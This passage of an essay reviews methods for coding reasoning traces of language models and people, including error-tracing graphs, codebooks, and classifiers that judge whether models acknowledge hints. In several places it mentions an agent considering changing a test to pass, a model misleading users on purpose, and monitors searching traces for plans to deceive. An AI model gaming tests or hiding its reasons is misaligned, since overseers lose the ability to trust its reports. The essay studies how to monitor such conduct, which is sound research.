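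These tests used the human segmentation as well. When a model segmented the traces itself, 96% of its mismatches with the human annotators were sentences that only one of them had split, and the model was the one that split nearly twice as often. Lee and colleagues judge from examples that the graphs keep roughly the same shape, but they give no overall rate of agreement on boundaries. The extra splitting would still raise any count of steps.

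### Following an error to the answer

Links are worth the work only if they reveal something that labels can't, and the best evidence that they do concerns errors. Lee and colleagues had a Gemini model judge whether each step was correct in traces from three reasoning models, which were answering competition mathematics (AIME) and graduate-level science (GPQA) questions. They then followed the links from the incorrect steps to see whether any reached the final answer.

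On average, 79.6% of the erroneous steps never connected to the final answer. Another 6.0% led to a correct answer, and 14.4% led to a wrong one. A monitor that counted errors would mostly count ones that had no bearing on the final answer.

The averages give equal weight to each combination of model and test, however few errors it contains. Across all 8,134 errors pooled together, 83% were unconnected and 11% led to a wrong answer. The main exception is GPT-oss-120B on AIME, where a third of the errors led to wrong answers, though that combination had only 61 errors.

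Missed links are a concern because they would make harmful errors look harmless, and the automatic coders are worst at identifying links. Lee and colleagues checked 30 of the unconnected errors by hand and found that 3 were unconnected only because the coder had missed a link. Most of the others belonged to an approach the model had abandoned or a step it had corrected. If that rate of missed links is typical, most errors are still unconnected, but the true share is closer to 72%.

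The 14.4% figure is less reliable. When GPT-5.1 instead of Gemini coded DeepSeek-R1's AIME traces, the share of unconnected errors hardly changed (89.3% to 89.7%), but the share leading to a wrong answer fell from 7.0% to 1.1%. In a manual check of 153 "errors" flagged by the error judge, about a fifth weren't errors. The links also describe how the text fits together, and they agreed poorly with a measure of influence based on hiding steps from the model's attention.

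The small segments also revealed checks that a paragraph code would tend to hide. The models checked intermediate steps 19.1 times per trace and final answers 6.1 times. According to the judge, 64% of the steps they explicitly corrected had already been right, compared with 84% of the new versions.

Links could be even more useful for catching misbehaviour. The programming agent's sentence "Maybe I could change the test instead" would get the same label whether or not the agent went on to change the test. An "execute" link to a later step would indicate that it did, while a "backtrack" link would indicate that it switched to another plan. Lee and colleagues could not test this use because they used mathematics, science and debate questions, where there was nothing to sabotage.

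### What a model's doubts offer a monitor

Three of the links record whether a reflection on a step is positive, uncertain or negative. Across the three reasoning models, steps followed by a positive reflection were correct 78% of the time, compared with 66% for uncertain reflections and 46% for negative ones. The judge assessed each step using only earlier parts of the trace, so it wasn't simply repeating the model's own reflection.

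These figures suggest that a step is more likely to be wrong when the model follows it with a remark such as "This seems off." A monitor with limited time could check those steps first. It couldn't rely on the model's evaluations alone, since 22% of the steps the model approved were wrong and nearly half of those it rejected were right.

The size of the effect also depends on the coder. The figures below are for DeepSeek-R1 on AIME.

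| Coder | Correct after positive reflection | After uncertain | After negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 78% | 60% | 49% |
| GPT-5.1 | 79% | 74% | 63% |

The order is the same, but the gap between positive and negative shrinks from 29 points to 15, so a developer who set an alarm threshold with one coder would have to set it again for the other. Doubt can also reveal only some problems, because a model may well express it when struggling with a calculation but has no reason to when misleading the user on purpose.

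### How the structural schemes compare

Lee and colleagues compare ReasoningFlow with five other schemes. PARC links each step to the premises needed to check it. R1-Thoughtology divides a trace into four stages, and the stage that reworks the first solution can repeat. LCoT2Tree and ReJump draw trees in which backtracking or checking starts a new branch. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) sorts sentences into eight categories, such as "plan generation" and "self checking", as part of a study of which sentences influence a model's answer.

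| Scheme | Segment | Segment labels | Kinds of link | Shape | Human agreement tested, according to Lee and colleagues' table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARC | paragraph | 1 | 1 | graph | yes |
| Thought Anchors | sentence | 8 | 1 | graph | yes |
| R1-Thoughtology | paragraph | 4 | none | line | no |
| LCoT2Tree | paragraph | 1 | 4 | tree | no |
| ReJump | paragraph | 1 | 3 | tree | no |
| ReasoningFlow | sentence or clause | 8 | 14 | graph | yes |

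A tree is enough for counting how often a model abandons an approach, and it takes much less work to code than 14 kinds of link. It is less suitable for tracing an error, because each step in a tree has only one parent, while an answer may combine several earlier results.

Bogdan and colleagues coded sentences rather than paragraphs because paragraphs are more likely to mix several steps. Their prompt let the model coder give a sentence more than one label, which is another way to handle "x should be 17, but I should double-check" without splitting it. In their analysis, though, each sentence has a single category.

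The last column of the table is doubtful. Lee and colleagues write in the text that none of the earlier work they discuss had tested agreement between annotators, which contradicts at least the "yes" for PARC. The "yes" for Thought Anchors also looks like a mistake. In the June 2025 version of that paper, GPT-4o assigned all the categories, and Bogdan and colleagues report no human coders. Their only test of the categories was to train a simple classifier to predict them from the model's internal activity, and it reached an average F1 of 0.71. This suggests that the labels correspond to something inside the model, but a classifier can learn consistently wrong labels just as well.

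A human check would have been useful. In the one trace that Bogdan and colleagues print at length, GPT-4o labelled "Let me check that" as uncertainty management and "Wait, let me check my calculations again" as self checking. The model then redid the calculation in nine lines of arithmetic, and GPT-4o labelled all nine "active computation". Lee and colleagues say that Thought Anchors always labels the steps in such a check as self checking, but it didn't in this trace. A codebook with rules for borderline cases might have prevented the misunderstanding.

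## One codebook of 28 elements for people and models

ThinkARM and ReasoningFlow were tested only on model traces, so they can't show whether people and models reason differently. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Kargupta, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies one codebook, with 28 elements in four groups, to both people and models. In the paper's revised version, from late 2026, GPT-4.1 codes 192,212 model traces and 1,346 transcripts of people thinking aloud.

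| Group | What it covers | Elements |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning invariants | qualities that should hold throughout | logical coherence, compositionality, productivity, conceptual processing |
| Meta-cognitive controls | choosing and monitoring how to reason | self-awareness, context awareness, strategy selection, goal management, evaluation |
| Reasoning representations | how the reasoner organizes information | sequential, hierarchical, network, ordinal, causal, temporal and spatial organization |
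| Reasoning operations | what the reasoner does with it | context alignment, knowledge alignment, verification, selective attention, adaptive detail management, decomposition and integration, representational restructuring, pattern recognition, abstraction, forward chaining, backward chaining, backtracking |

Some of the distinctions between elements are subtle. "Verification" means checking a step or conclusion against a criterion, while "evaluation" means judging how well the reasoning is going overall. Forward chaining works from known facts towards the goal, and backward chaining works from the goal back to what it requires.

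Each element comes from psychological theory and has a reference. The reference for spatial organization is Edward Tolman's 1948 article on the mental maps of rats and people. Tolman could infer a map from the route a rat took, but GPT-4.1 has only words to work from. Deciding which words count as evidence for each element is the hard part of writing such a codebook.

### Overlapping spans

GPT-4.1 marks the spans of text that show each element, then scores the element for the whole trace as 0 (absent), 1 (partially present) or 2 (present). Spans can overlap, so a coder doesn't have to decide whether "x should be 17, but I should double-check" is reasoning or planning.

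| Element | Text | Characters |
|---|---|---|
| verification | both sentences | 0–59 |
| goal management | "Let me check the total." | 0–22 |
| forward chaining | "24 times 6 is 144, so 844 was wrong." | 24–59 |
| backtracking | "so 844 was wrong." | 43–59 |

Kargupta and colleagues turn the spans into a graph that records whether one element follows another, lies inside it or covers nearly the same text. Under their rule as printed, a span counts as lying inside an earlier one only if it ends at the same point or later. The plan "Let me check the total" ends before the check that contains it, so the graph would show it as the step after the check rather than as part of it. The SAT study added paragraph codes to capture this kind of plan within a check.

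The rule makes their findings about the order of elements less certain, but it probably doesn't weaken the main finding, which is only about how traces begin. On algorithmic and diagnosis problems, successful traces tended to begin with selective attention (picking out the relevant details), while traces in general most often began with forward chaining.

### How they developed and checked the codebook

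The researchers developed the codebook on recordings of 18 people who thought aloud while solving problems and were allowed to use web search and notes. Two coders scored every recording on all 28 elements, and the researchers kept the lower of the two scores. The same coders then reviewed GPT-4.1's codes and explanations over several rounds while the researchers rewrote the model's instructions.

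Keeping the lower score reduces false positives but misses more real cases. Suppose each coder independently overlooks an element in 20% of the recordings that contain it and wrongly sees it in 10% of the others. The rule then finds the element in only 64% of the recordings that contain it (0.8 × 0.8) and wrongly records it in 1% of the others. It undercounts most the elements that coders find hardest to agree on. It also hides their disagreement, since a 2 and a 0 are recorded as 0, the same as two zeros.

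The revised paper and its appendices report no measure of agreement between GPT-4.1 and people on reasoning traces. The November 2025 version says that human evaluation validated the coding, but reviewing a model's codes while rewriting its prompt is part of building the coder and does not test it on new traces.

The revised paper reports only one agreement figure, for the different task of coding which elements 1,598 research papers had studied. Two people and GPT-4.1 coded a subset, with an intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement on scores) of 0.593. That is the reliability of the three coders' average. By the standard formula, the reliability of one coder would be only about 0.33. GPT-4.1 then coded the full set alone, with instructions improved through human feedback, so I would not put much weight on the finding that only 13% of the papers dealt with self-awareness.

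### Correcting for length

The direct comparison uses 450 model traces, far fewer than the headline number. The researchers wrote 30 problems that need no special expertise. Fifteen models each produced one trace per problem, and 236 people produced the 1,346 transcripts by solving some of the problems.

The model traces have a median of 475 words and the transcripts 326, and longer texts show more elements. Kargupta and colleagues therefore multiply each score by log 368 / log w, where w is the number of words in the trace and 368 is the median over both groups. This adjustment can raise scores above the scale's intended maximum of 2. A score of 2 becomes 1.92 in a 475-word trace and 2.04 in a 326-word transcript, and it would become 5.1 in a 10-word transcript.

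The correction for length may be too weak. The researchers found that each doubling in length adds a similar amount to a transcript's total score. Suppose the total is 0 at 20 words and rises by 5 with each doubling. It would be 20.1 at 326 words and 22.8 at 475, a 13% gap. The correction changes these to 20.6 and 21.9, leaving a 7% gap due only to length. That gap is too small to explain the largest differences between people and models, but it could explain some of the smaller ones.

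### What differed between people and models

After the correction, 25 of the 28 elements were more common in model traces. The last two columns below show how the scores changed between story problems, which have a clear method and answer, and case analyses, which have neither.

| Element | People | Models | Change, people | Change, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| logical coherence | 1.32 | 1.90 | −0.37 | −0.23 |
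| sequential organization | 1.09 | 1.82 | −0.49 | −0.41 |
| forward chaining | 1.11 | 1.69 | −0.72 | −0.64 |
| hierarchical organization | 0.34 | 0.90 | +0.23 | +0.24 |
| goal management | 0.79 | 1.21 | +0.08 | −0.38 |
| evaluation | 0.61 | 0.94 | −0.08 | −0.72 |
| verification | 0.41 | 0.67 | −0.16 | −0.76 |
| self-awareness | 0.86 | 0.80 | +0.12 | −0.16 |
| context awareness | 0.62 | 0.51 | +0.66 | +0.79 |

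According to the abstract of the November 2025 version, which had only 54 human traces, people use "hierarchical nesting" and monitor themselves, while models rely on "shallow forward chaining". In the larger comparison, models score higher than people on hierarchical organization, verification and evaluation, as well as on forward chaining. "Hierarchical nesting" may have meant spans inside other spans, but it is worth checking the revision before citing the earlier abstract.

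Kargupta and colleagues conclude that models check their work much less when a problem has no answer they can recompute, and they connect this to training that rewards verifiable answers. People monitor their work about as much on these problems as on others, and keep track of their goals slightly more.

I find these changes more convincing than the overall levels because they compare speech with speech and model text with model text. Coding errors can still affect them. If GPT-4.1 misses many spoken checks, it will also underestimate how much people's checking falls. But missing a constant share of cases can't turn a fall into a rise, so the opposite changes in goal management are harder to attribute to coding errors.

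Logical coherence averaged 1.81 in the human transcripts with correct answers and 1.02 in those with incorrect ones, while in models the gap was under 0.2. This matters for monitoring because a model's trace can apparently read smoothly even when its reasoning has failed. Verification was more informative, at 0.79 in correct model traces and 0.21 in incorrect ones.

However, GPT-4.1 also judged whether the answers were correct. If it is biased toward a certain kind of argument, it could give that argument a high coherence score and also mark its conclusion correct. The two measurements would then be related partly because the same model produced both.

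### Whether a code means the same in speech and in text

In one problem, which begins "You feel disconnected from a close friend", the friend is slow to answer texts. A participant answered as the person in the story, saying "the reason it hurts is because timely texting is important to me". GPT-4.1 coded the passage as self-awareness. The model Olmo-3-7B instead reasoned as an outsider, referring to "the situation the user described".

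The codebook defines self-awareness as assessing one's own knowledge, abilities and chances of solving the task. GPT-4.1 applied this code to a participant's description of feelings about a friend, which is part of the problem's content. It also coded a remark about whether the friendship was meeting the participant's emotional needs as "evaluation", an element meant for judging one's own reasoning. People scored higher than models on self-awareness and context awareness, and some of that difference may come from answering in the first person.

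Transcripts of speech may also understate people's reasoning because, as Kargupta and colleagues acknowledge, people don't voice well-practised steps. Automatic transcription adds errors too. Wurgaft and colleagues had to filter out phrases such as "Thank you.", which their transcription program tended to produce from silence.

Even a model told to sound like a student doesn't write like one. Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, used 630 remarks by 10 students working on chemistry problems. They gave GPT-4.1 a student's previous remark and asked it to act as a novice and produce the next one. In one case the student had said only "Two atoms", and GPT-4.1 began "Alright, let me try to lay this out step by step" before giving a full solution.

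They measured coherence by how close in meaning each remark was to what came before it. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, GPT-4.1's remarks scored 0.22 higher than the students', and 0.44 higher when the model also received the problem and the tutor's feedback. Some of the 0.44 gap may come from GPT-4.1 repeating the problem, which a student looking at the screen has no reason to do. A second model showed the same pattern.

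This is imitation after a short prompt, so it is weak evidence about the traces models write for their own use. But it suggests that a coherence code will partly distinguish polished text from speech. The human transcripts' lower scores could reflect how people talk as well as how they think.

If a coder detects an element more reliably in models' traces than in people's, it can report a difference that doesn't exist. Suppose 30% of traces in both groups contain the element. In both groups, the coder correctly leaves unmarked 95% of the traces without the element (a specificity of 0.95). It finds 90% of the traces with the element for models but only 70% for people (sensitivities of 0.9 and 0.7), because people express the element in less familiar words. The coder would then mark the element in 30.5% of models' traces and 24.5% of people's.

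| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked | 0.30 × 0.9 = 27.0% | 0.30 × 0.7 = 21.0% |
| Wrongly marked | 0.70 × 0.05 = 3.5% | 0.70 × 0.05 = 3.5% |
| Reported | 30.5% | 24.5% |

The coder reports a difference of six percentage points where there is none. With 450 model traces and 1,346 transcripts, this difference would be statistically significant in a standard test (z is about 2.4), and collecting more traces would make the false result look more certain.

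If the researchers knew both error rates for each group, they could recover the truth:

true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives 30% for both models (0.255 / 0.85) and people (0.195 / 0.65). But they would have to measure the rates separately on speech and on model text. A single accuracy figure for both would not show the problem, and neither would a test on model traces alone.

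### How well models code human protocols

The best evidence on models coding human speech comes from the Game of 24 recordings. Wurgaft and colleagues found that all seven models agreed with the human coders less than the two human coders agreed with each other. Every gap was statistically significant (p < 0.002), but the best models' agreement scores on individual trials overlapped a good deal with the human ones. Even when a model and a person disagreed strongly, the model's graph usually kept the main path from the starting numbers to 24.

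Conditions favoured the models. The game has fixed rules, a program caught illegal steps, and the prompt included ten examples coded by the research team. The two human coders were members of that team, so the models might have agreed less with outside coders. The humans had one advantage, a tool that drew the graph as they worked.

The study also used Llama 3.3 70B to filter out recordings whose transcripts contained nothing relevant to the game. Coders never see a recording that the model wrongly discards, so agreement figures can't measure these errors. Researchers who use a model to filter data should have people check a sample of what it discards.

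### Categories that models write

Models can also write the codebook. In *TRACES*, Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini to identify the types of step in 100 traces on mathematics problems. After merging overlapping types, they had 13 categories, including "problem restatement", "definition recall", "exploration", "verification" and "final conclusion". They call this set ReasonType and trained a small classifier to apply it while a model is still writing.

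The aim was to stop models that carry on after finding the answer. On training problems that the models solved, they first reached the correct answer about a third of the way through their steps on average. Before that point they wrote more restatements and definitions, which the researchers call constructive steps. Afterwards they wrote more verifications and conclusions, which they call evaluative. The program tracks

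R = constructive steps / (constructive steps + evaluative steps)

and stops the model when R falls far enough. After four constructive steps and one evaluative step, R is 0.8, and five more evaluative steps bring it down to 0.4. The method saved 20–50% of tokens on the standard benchmarks at similar accuracy, though harder problems needed a more cautious threshold.

The shift is weaker evidence about reasoning than it seems, because much of it follows from how the categories are defined. A "final conclusion" can hardly come before the answer, and a model normally restates a problem at the start. The categories can still reasonably be used to save tokens, since the test there is whether the answers remain correct. But the overlap with position would be a serious problem if they were used as evidence that models verify their answers, because the classifier could be recognizing text that usually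 comes late.

In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026) also have models test the categories. Their system, AdaMAST, reads the records of an AI agent's work and lists the ways the agent fails, so its codes describe failures rather than reasoning steps. One code, "premature reasoning truncation", is for an agent that stops partway through a derivation and gives an intermediate result as its answer.

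Before anyone uses the list, four model coders apply it to five new traces. They look for errors separately and keep those that at least two of them found. They then assign codes and discuss disagreements for up to two rounds. The list passes if their mean pairwise kappa reaches 0.75 for broad areas of failure and they meet a minimum for coverage. Otherwise the system merges, adds or relabels codes and repeats the test on another five traces, up to five times.

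Using new traces each round avoids the BIASTRACE pilot's mistake of reusing its 12 traces. But five traces are very few, and the system stops at the first round that succeeds. If a poor list had a 20% chance of passing any one round by luck, it would have a 67% chance of passing at least one of five rounds. The four coders also share a growing set of rules and examples, which makes them less independent.

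Cemri and colleagues say that passing shows only that coders can apply the list consistently, so they also compared model codes with human ones. Four software engineering experts annotated 117 agent traces. A panel of four models reached a kappa of 0.682 with the experts when using AdaMAST's codes, but only 0.516 when using the 20 categories the experts had used. This is good evidence that a model can write usable categories, at least for broad areas of failure.

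The codes are specific to the system they came from. Lists for six kinds of task had an average overlap of 0.14 (the number of codes two lists share divided by the number that appear in either). The 28 elements instead apply to everything, which allows comparisons, but they fit no task especially well. Specific codes are probably more useful to a developer watching one agent, while comparing people with models requires common codes.

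When they made a model go through the failure codes one at a time before predicting whether a run had succeeded, its accuracy fell by 13 to 24 percentage points because it predicted failure too often. A model that has to look for 28 elements in every trace may similarly find too many, though nobody has shown this.

### Why agreement between similar models is weaker evidence

Agreement between coders is evidence of accuracy only if they are unlikely to make the same mistakes. Suppose three coders each assign a yes/no code, and each is wrong on 20% of segments. In the first case below, their errors are independent. In the second, all three are wrong on the same 10% of segments, and their other errors are independent.

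| | Independent errors | Partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Each coder wrong | 20% | 20% |
| Two coders agree | 68% | 82% |
| All three wrong | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| Majority wrong | 10.4% | 13.1% |

When coders share errors, agreement rises from 68% to 82% even though no coder has become more accurate. Unanimous mistakes become more than 12 times as common, so a researcher who reviews only the disagreements would miss half of each coder's errors.

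Models are likely to share errors because they learn from much of the same text, and some learn from each other's output. Copies of one model are an extreme case. Borchers and colleagues also asked GPT-4.1 twice for the probability that a student would get the next step right. The two sets of predictions correlated at about 0.77, but with only the student's previous remark as context, the correlation with the students' actual results was 0.03. GPT-4.1 predicted an average success rate of 69% when the true rate was about 36%, an error that averaging more runs would not have corrected.

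Using different models helps somewhat. When Cemri and colleagues replaced their mixed panel with four copies of GPT-5.4, kappa with the human experts fell from 0.682 to 0.625. This fits the idea that copies of one model share errors, but the other models may have been better coders. The mixed panel also included both GPT-5.4 and its smaller version. This is only one comparison, and the difference is modest.

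A coding model's errors can also depend on whether it helped write the text. GPT-4.1 helped refine some of the 18,000 image-problem traces in the 28-element study and then coded them. It may classify its own phrasing more easily, or detect an element there that it would miss in text from another source.

Agreement between two people who learned a codebook separately is better evidence than agreement between two models from the same family, even when the kappas are identical. The two people usually bring different backgrounds to the codebook, and they can say why they chose a code. People share errors too, though, especially if one researcher trained them all.

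### Correcting estimates with a human-coded sample

Researchers can use an imperfect model coder and still get a sound estimate, provided that people code a random sample of the same traces. Prediction-powered inference does this by measuring the model's average error on the sample and adding it to the model's result. With f for the model's code and y for the human code (1 if the element is present, 0 if not), N traces in total and n in the sample,

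corrected share = (1/N) Σ f + (1/n) Σ (y − f)

where the first sum covers all the traces and the second only the human-coded ones.

The figures show what people would find on average if they coded 200 random traces from each group in the earlier example of a false six-point difference.

| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Model coder's share, all traces | 30.5% | 24.5% |
| Human coders' count in the sample | 60 | 60 |
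| Model coder's count in the sample | 61 | 49 |
| Correction | −1/200 = −0.5 points | +11/200 = +5.5 points |
| Corrected share | 30.0% | 30.0% |

Adding the model's codes to the 200 human codes narrows the margin of error on each corrected share from about 6 points to about 5. A more accurate model coder would narrow it further, and a bad one would widen it without biasing the estimate.

One person working at the pace of the Game of 24 coders would need about 33 hours to code 200 transcripts. This seems manageable for a study of this size, although 28 elements might take longer to code than one graph. The recordings of 18 people can't serve as the sample, because the team used them to write the instructions and they came from different problems.

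Design-based supervised learning uses the same idea but corrects the code for each trace:

corrected code = f + (r/π)(y − f)

Here r is 1 if a person coded the trace and 0 if not, and π is the probability, fixed in advance, that the trace would be in the sample. The average of the corrected codes is the estimated share, and it equals the result of the first formula if every trace has the same chance of selection. Researchers can also use the corrected codes in a regression, for example to test whether an element is associated with correct answers.

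The sampling probabilities can differ between traces, which helps with rare codes. Suppose a model coder marks 100 of 10,000 traces as containing a plan to deceive. People review 50 of the marked traces (half) and 495 of the others (5%). They reject 20 of the 50 and find 2 missed cases among the 495. Each rejected case counts twice and each missed case 20 times, so the corrected total is 100 − 40 + 40 = 100.

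The model coder's total was right, but an estimated 40 of its 100 alarms were false and it missed about 40 real cases. The estimate of missed cases is very uncertain, because finding four missed cases instead of two would double it. Both methods correct totals and averages, and treat the human codes as the truth. A monitor can't use them to identify which of the other 9,405 unmarked traces contain a plan to deceive.

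## Three classifiers applied to the same traces

Correcting a model coder against human codes assumes that people agree on what the code means, but they don't yet agree on what "faithfulness" means. Researchers often measure faithfulness by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a coder decides whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

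The best-known version is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), which reports that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints it followed only 39% of the time. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) gave 12 open models 498 questions with five of the same kinds of hint. A sycophancy hint presents the answer as a suggestion from someone such as a professor, and a consistency hint presents it as the model's own earlier answer. The other three put the answer in the question's metadata, in the code that grades it, or in information the model isn't supposed to have.

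The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 runs, roughly a third of the total. Young then had three automatic classifiers code those traces.

| Classifier | How it decides | Traces coded as acknowledging the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern search | looks for 38 patterns of wording, such as "the professor suggested" | 74.4% |
| Pipeline | runs the same search, then takes a majority vote of three models on traces with no match | 82.6% |
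| Sonnet judge | Claude Sonnet 4 decides whether the hint served as a reason for the answer | 69.7% |

The three models can only add acknowledgements, so the pipeline's rate can't be lower than the pattern search's. For DeepSeek-R1, the pipeline gives 94.8% and the Sonnet judge 74.8%. Chen and colleagues' 39% also came from a Sonnet-based classifier, but with a different prompt and model version, so the classifier may not explain the whole gap.

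### A disagreement that runs one way

The pipeline and the Sonnet judge disagree most about sycophancy hints.

| | Sonnet: acknowledges | Sonnet: does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline: acknowledges | 1,095 | 883 | 1,978 |
| Pipeline: does not | 2 | 54 | 56 |
| Total | 1,097 | 937 | 2,034 |

The pipeline and the Sonnet judge agree on (1,095 + 54) / 2,034 = 56.5% of the traces. The pipeline accepts 97.2% and the judge 53.9%, so they would agree by chance on 0.972 × 0.539 + 0.028 × 0.461 = 53.7%. Kappa is (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537), or 0.06.

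The pipeline accepts all but 2 of the 1,097 traces that the Sonnet judge accepts, so the two aren't close to guessing, even though a kappa this low usually suggests that. They seem to use the same scale with different cut-offs. With the pipeline accepting 1,978 traces and the judge 1,097, kappa can't be higher than 0.064. McNemar's test, which uses only the disagreements, gives (883 − 2)² / (883 + 2) = 877, and values above about 3.8 are already unlikely to be due to chance.

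The same calculation gives different results for the other hints. The last column below, calculated from Young's counts, shows the highest kappa the two classifiers could reach given their totals.

| Hint | Pipeline | Sonnet | Only pipeline accepts | Only Sonnet accepts | Kappa | Highest possible kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sycophancy | 97% | 54% | 883 | 2 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| consistency | 69% | 36% | 267 | 52 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
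| metadata | 60% | 70% | 151 | 297 | 0.36 | 0.79 |
| unethical | 88% | 79% | 432 | 141 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| grader | 81% | 78% | 313 | 230 | 0.42 | 0.91 |

(The table omits the pattern search because Young's figures for it by hint type average about 82%, which doesn't match the overall 74.4%.)

For grader hints, the classifiers disagree about 543 of the 2,829 traces, and their overall rates are close only because the disagreements nearly cancel. Young's conclusion that the choice of classifier barely matters for these hints is therefore true of the overall rate but not of individual traces. Moving a cut-off would make the sycophancy codes agree, but it would do little for the grader codes because the classifiers pick out different traces.

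### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

Young attributes the disagreement to two definitions of acknowledging a hint. The pattern search counts any mention of the hint, while the Sonnet judge requires the trace to present the hint as a reason for the answer. Suppose a trace mentions that the professor suggested B, works through the chemistry and concludes "I also arrive at B". The pattern search counts the hint as acknowledged because the trace mentions the professor. The Sonnet judge doesn't count it, because it classifies the chemistry as an independent analysis that happens to reach the same answer.

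The right definition depends on what someone wants to know. A mention is enough to tell whether a reader would find out about the professor, but not whether the model admits being influenced. For the second question, the professor trace is a bad sign, because the model had given a different answer without the hint.

The choice of classifier also changes which models rank highest. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 under the pipeline, at 98.9%, but seventh under the Sonnet judge, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth to third. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.67, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.90, so 12 models are too few to say how stable the order is.

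Some of this change in ranking could come from differences in which hints the models followed. Each model's overall rate pools all five kinds, so a model that mostly followed sycophancy hints would drop furthest under the stricter classifier, even if it wrote about every hint just as the others did. Ranking the models separately for each kind of hint would remove this problem.

It is reasonable to expect these classifiers to disagree, because a search for wording and a judgement about reasons measure different things. A kappa of 0.06 between them is therefore not evidence about the reliability of either. Young largely accepts this and describes the gap as a difference in constructs instead of measurement error. The disagreement is still a problem because researchers publish both kinds of number as "faithfulness", and readers compare them.

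The difference between the two definitions also doesn't explain all of the disagreement. If a trace must mention a hint to present it as a reason, the Sonnet judge should accept almost nothing that the pipeline rejects. That holds for sycophancy, but across all five hints the Sonnet judge accepts 722 traces that the pipeline rejects. Some of these refer to the hint indirectly. In one of Young's examples, the model chooses the answer that best fits "the expected format", which the Sonnet judge interprets as an allusion to the metadata. The pipeline may have rejected others because Young cut the traces to 4,000 characters before its three models read them, which could have removed an acknowledgement.

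Young changed the definition and the classifier together, so the study can't separate their effects. Testing one model with both definitions, and two models with the same definition, would separate them. The study also has no human codes, so it doesn't show how people would have classified the 883 disputed sycophancy traces.

Young recommends that researchers report a range, such as 69.7–82.6%. Two separate figures would be clearer, one for traces that mention the hint and one for traces that give it as a reason, because a range suggests a single quantity measured imprecisely. Cost is no obstacle, since the Sonnet judge coded all 10,276 traces for $49.

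### A judge that uses a label more freely than a person

Coders can apply different thresholds even when they have the same written definitions. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) studied how models weigh conflicting sources. In one scenario, an analyst in a workplace message thread puts a company's customer retention at 49%, with an impossibly narrow confidence interval, while the other sources put it at about 82%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the interval "suspicious" in its trace, but decided to give the analyst's figure "significant weight" and settled on 52–55%.

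Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, coded each trace's attitude to its sources. One researcher checked this coding by coding 100 random traces without seeing the model's codes. Three of the five labels illustrate different problems.

| Label | Both | Only the model | Only the person | Neither | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| defers to | 52 | 27 | 2 | 19 | 0.39 |
| questions | 13 | 8 | 11 | 68 | 0.46 |
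| notes a conflict of interest | 1 | 0 | 2 | 97 | 0.49 |

The model applied "defers to" in 79 traces and the person in 54, and again nearly all the disagreements were traces that only the model labeled. This could happen with a trace like Sonnet's, since giving a source significant weight might or might not count as deferring to it. A stricter rule would probably help, such as requiring the final estimate to be closer to that source's figure than to anyone else's. Pradhan and Goley don't rely on this label for their main claims.

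"Questions" has a higher kappa but is harder to fix. The model applied it to 21 traces and the person to 24, but they agreed on only 13 of them. Pradhan and Goley infer that the model is the more cautious coder and that their reported rates of questioning are therefore probably too low, but a difference of three traces in 100 is weak evidence for that.

### A definition that coders can check against a text

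People can agree well on a code called faithfulness if they can look up the answer. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) gave models a question with reference passages and had people code each step of the resulting traces. A step counted as faithful if the passages stated everything it claimed or if it followed logically from them. On 2,044 steps, pairs of coders reached a kappa of 0.82 for whether a step was faithful and 0.75 for the type of error. The traces were relatively hard to code, because the researchers had picked ones on which three model judges disagreed.

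According to the passage in one example, "almost all" advances in genetic research give rise to ethical dilemmas, but the model's conclusion is that every advance does. A coder can compare the two sentences and record an overreaching claim. The definition also settles cases that coders might otherwise disagree on. One trace includes the correct statement that Bromma is a district of Stockholm, but this isn't in the passages, so the step is unfaithful. The Sonnet judge in Young's study had no such text to check and had to decide what role a remark played in an argument.

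The procedure probably helped as well. Pham and colleagues first dropped questions that can't be answered from the passage alone, which removed 65% of one set of exam questions and 52% of another. They trained four coders on the categories and had them work independently in two pairs, with a fifth person to settle disputes afterwards. For each trace, the coders chose among only four of the eight error types. Both coders in a pair also decided whether a trace was suitable before coding it. This screening was sensible, but it may have removed some ambiguous traces, so kappa could be lower on unscreened traces.

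The 0.82 figure is also not directly comparable with the figures for hints, because it comes from two trained people using the same definition, while the hint figures come from two programs using different ones. Pham and colleagues also use a different code, which they call context faithfulness to distinguish it from faithfulness to how the model reached its answer. A step can follow perfectly from the passage without having played any part in producing the answer.

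### Agreement about something that is almost always there

In GRACE, 29–49% of the steps are unfaithful, depending on the source of the questions, so prevalence had little effect on kappa. Prevalence had a large effect in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), in which GPT-5.4 assessed freedom of expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students checked whether each assessment included the four steps of the court's test, such as asking whether the interference was lawful and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. They coded the model's answers because OpenAI doesn't release the traces.

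The students disagreed about only 11 of the 240 steps. Pairs of students agreed on 97% of the steps on average, but a version of kappa for three coders was 0.14.

The published figures imply that only 13 of the students' 720 codes were "missing". Two codes drawn from such a pool match 96.45% of the time, which leaves very little for the coders to earn:

kappa = (0.9694 − 0.9645) / (1 − 0.9645) ≈ 0.14.

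Raina and colleagues are partly right that the low kappa is an artifact of nearly every step being present. The students did agree that GPT-5.4 almost always includes the four steps, and kappa doesn't reflect this. But the 13 "missing" codes were spread over 11 disagreements, so the three students never all marked the same step as missing. When one student marked a step as missing, another agreed only about 15% of the time, compared with 98% for "present".

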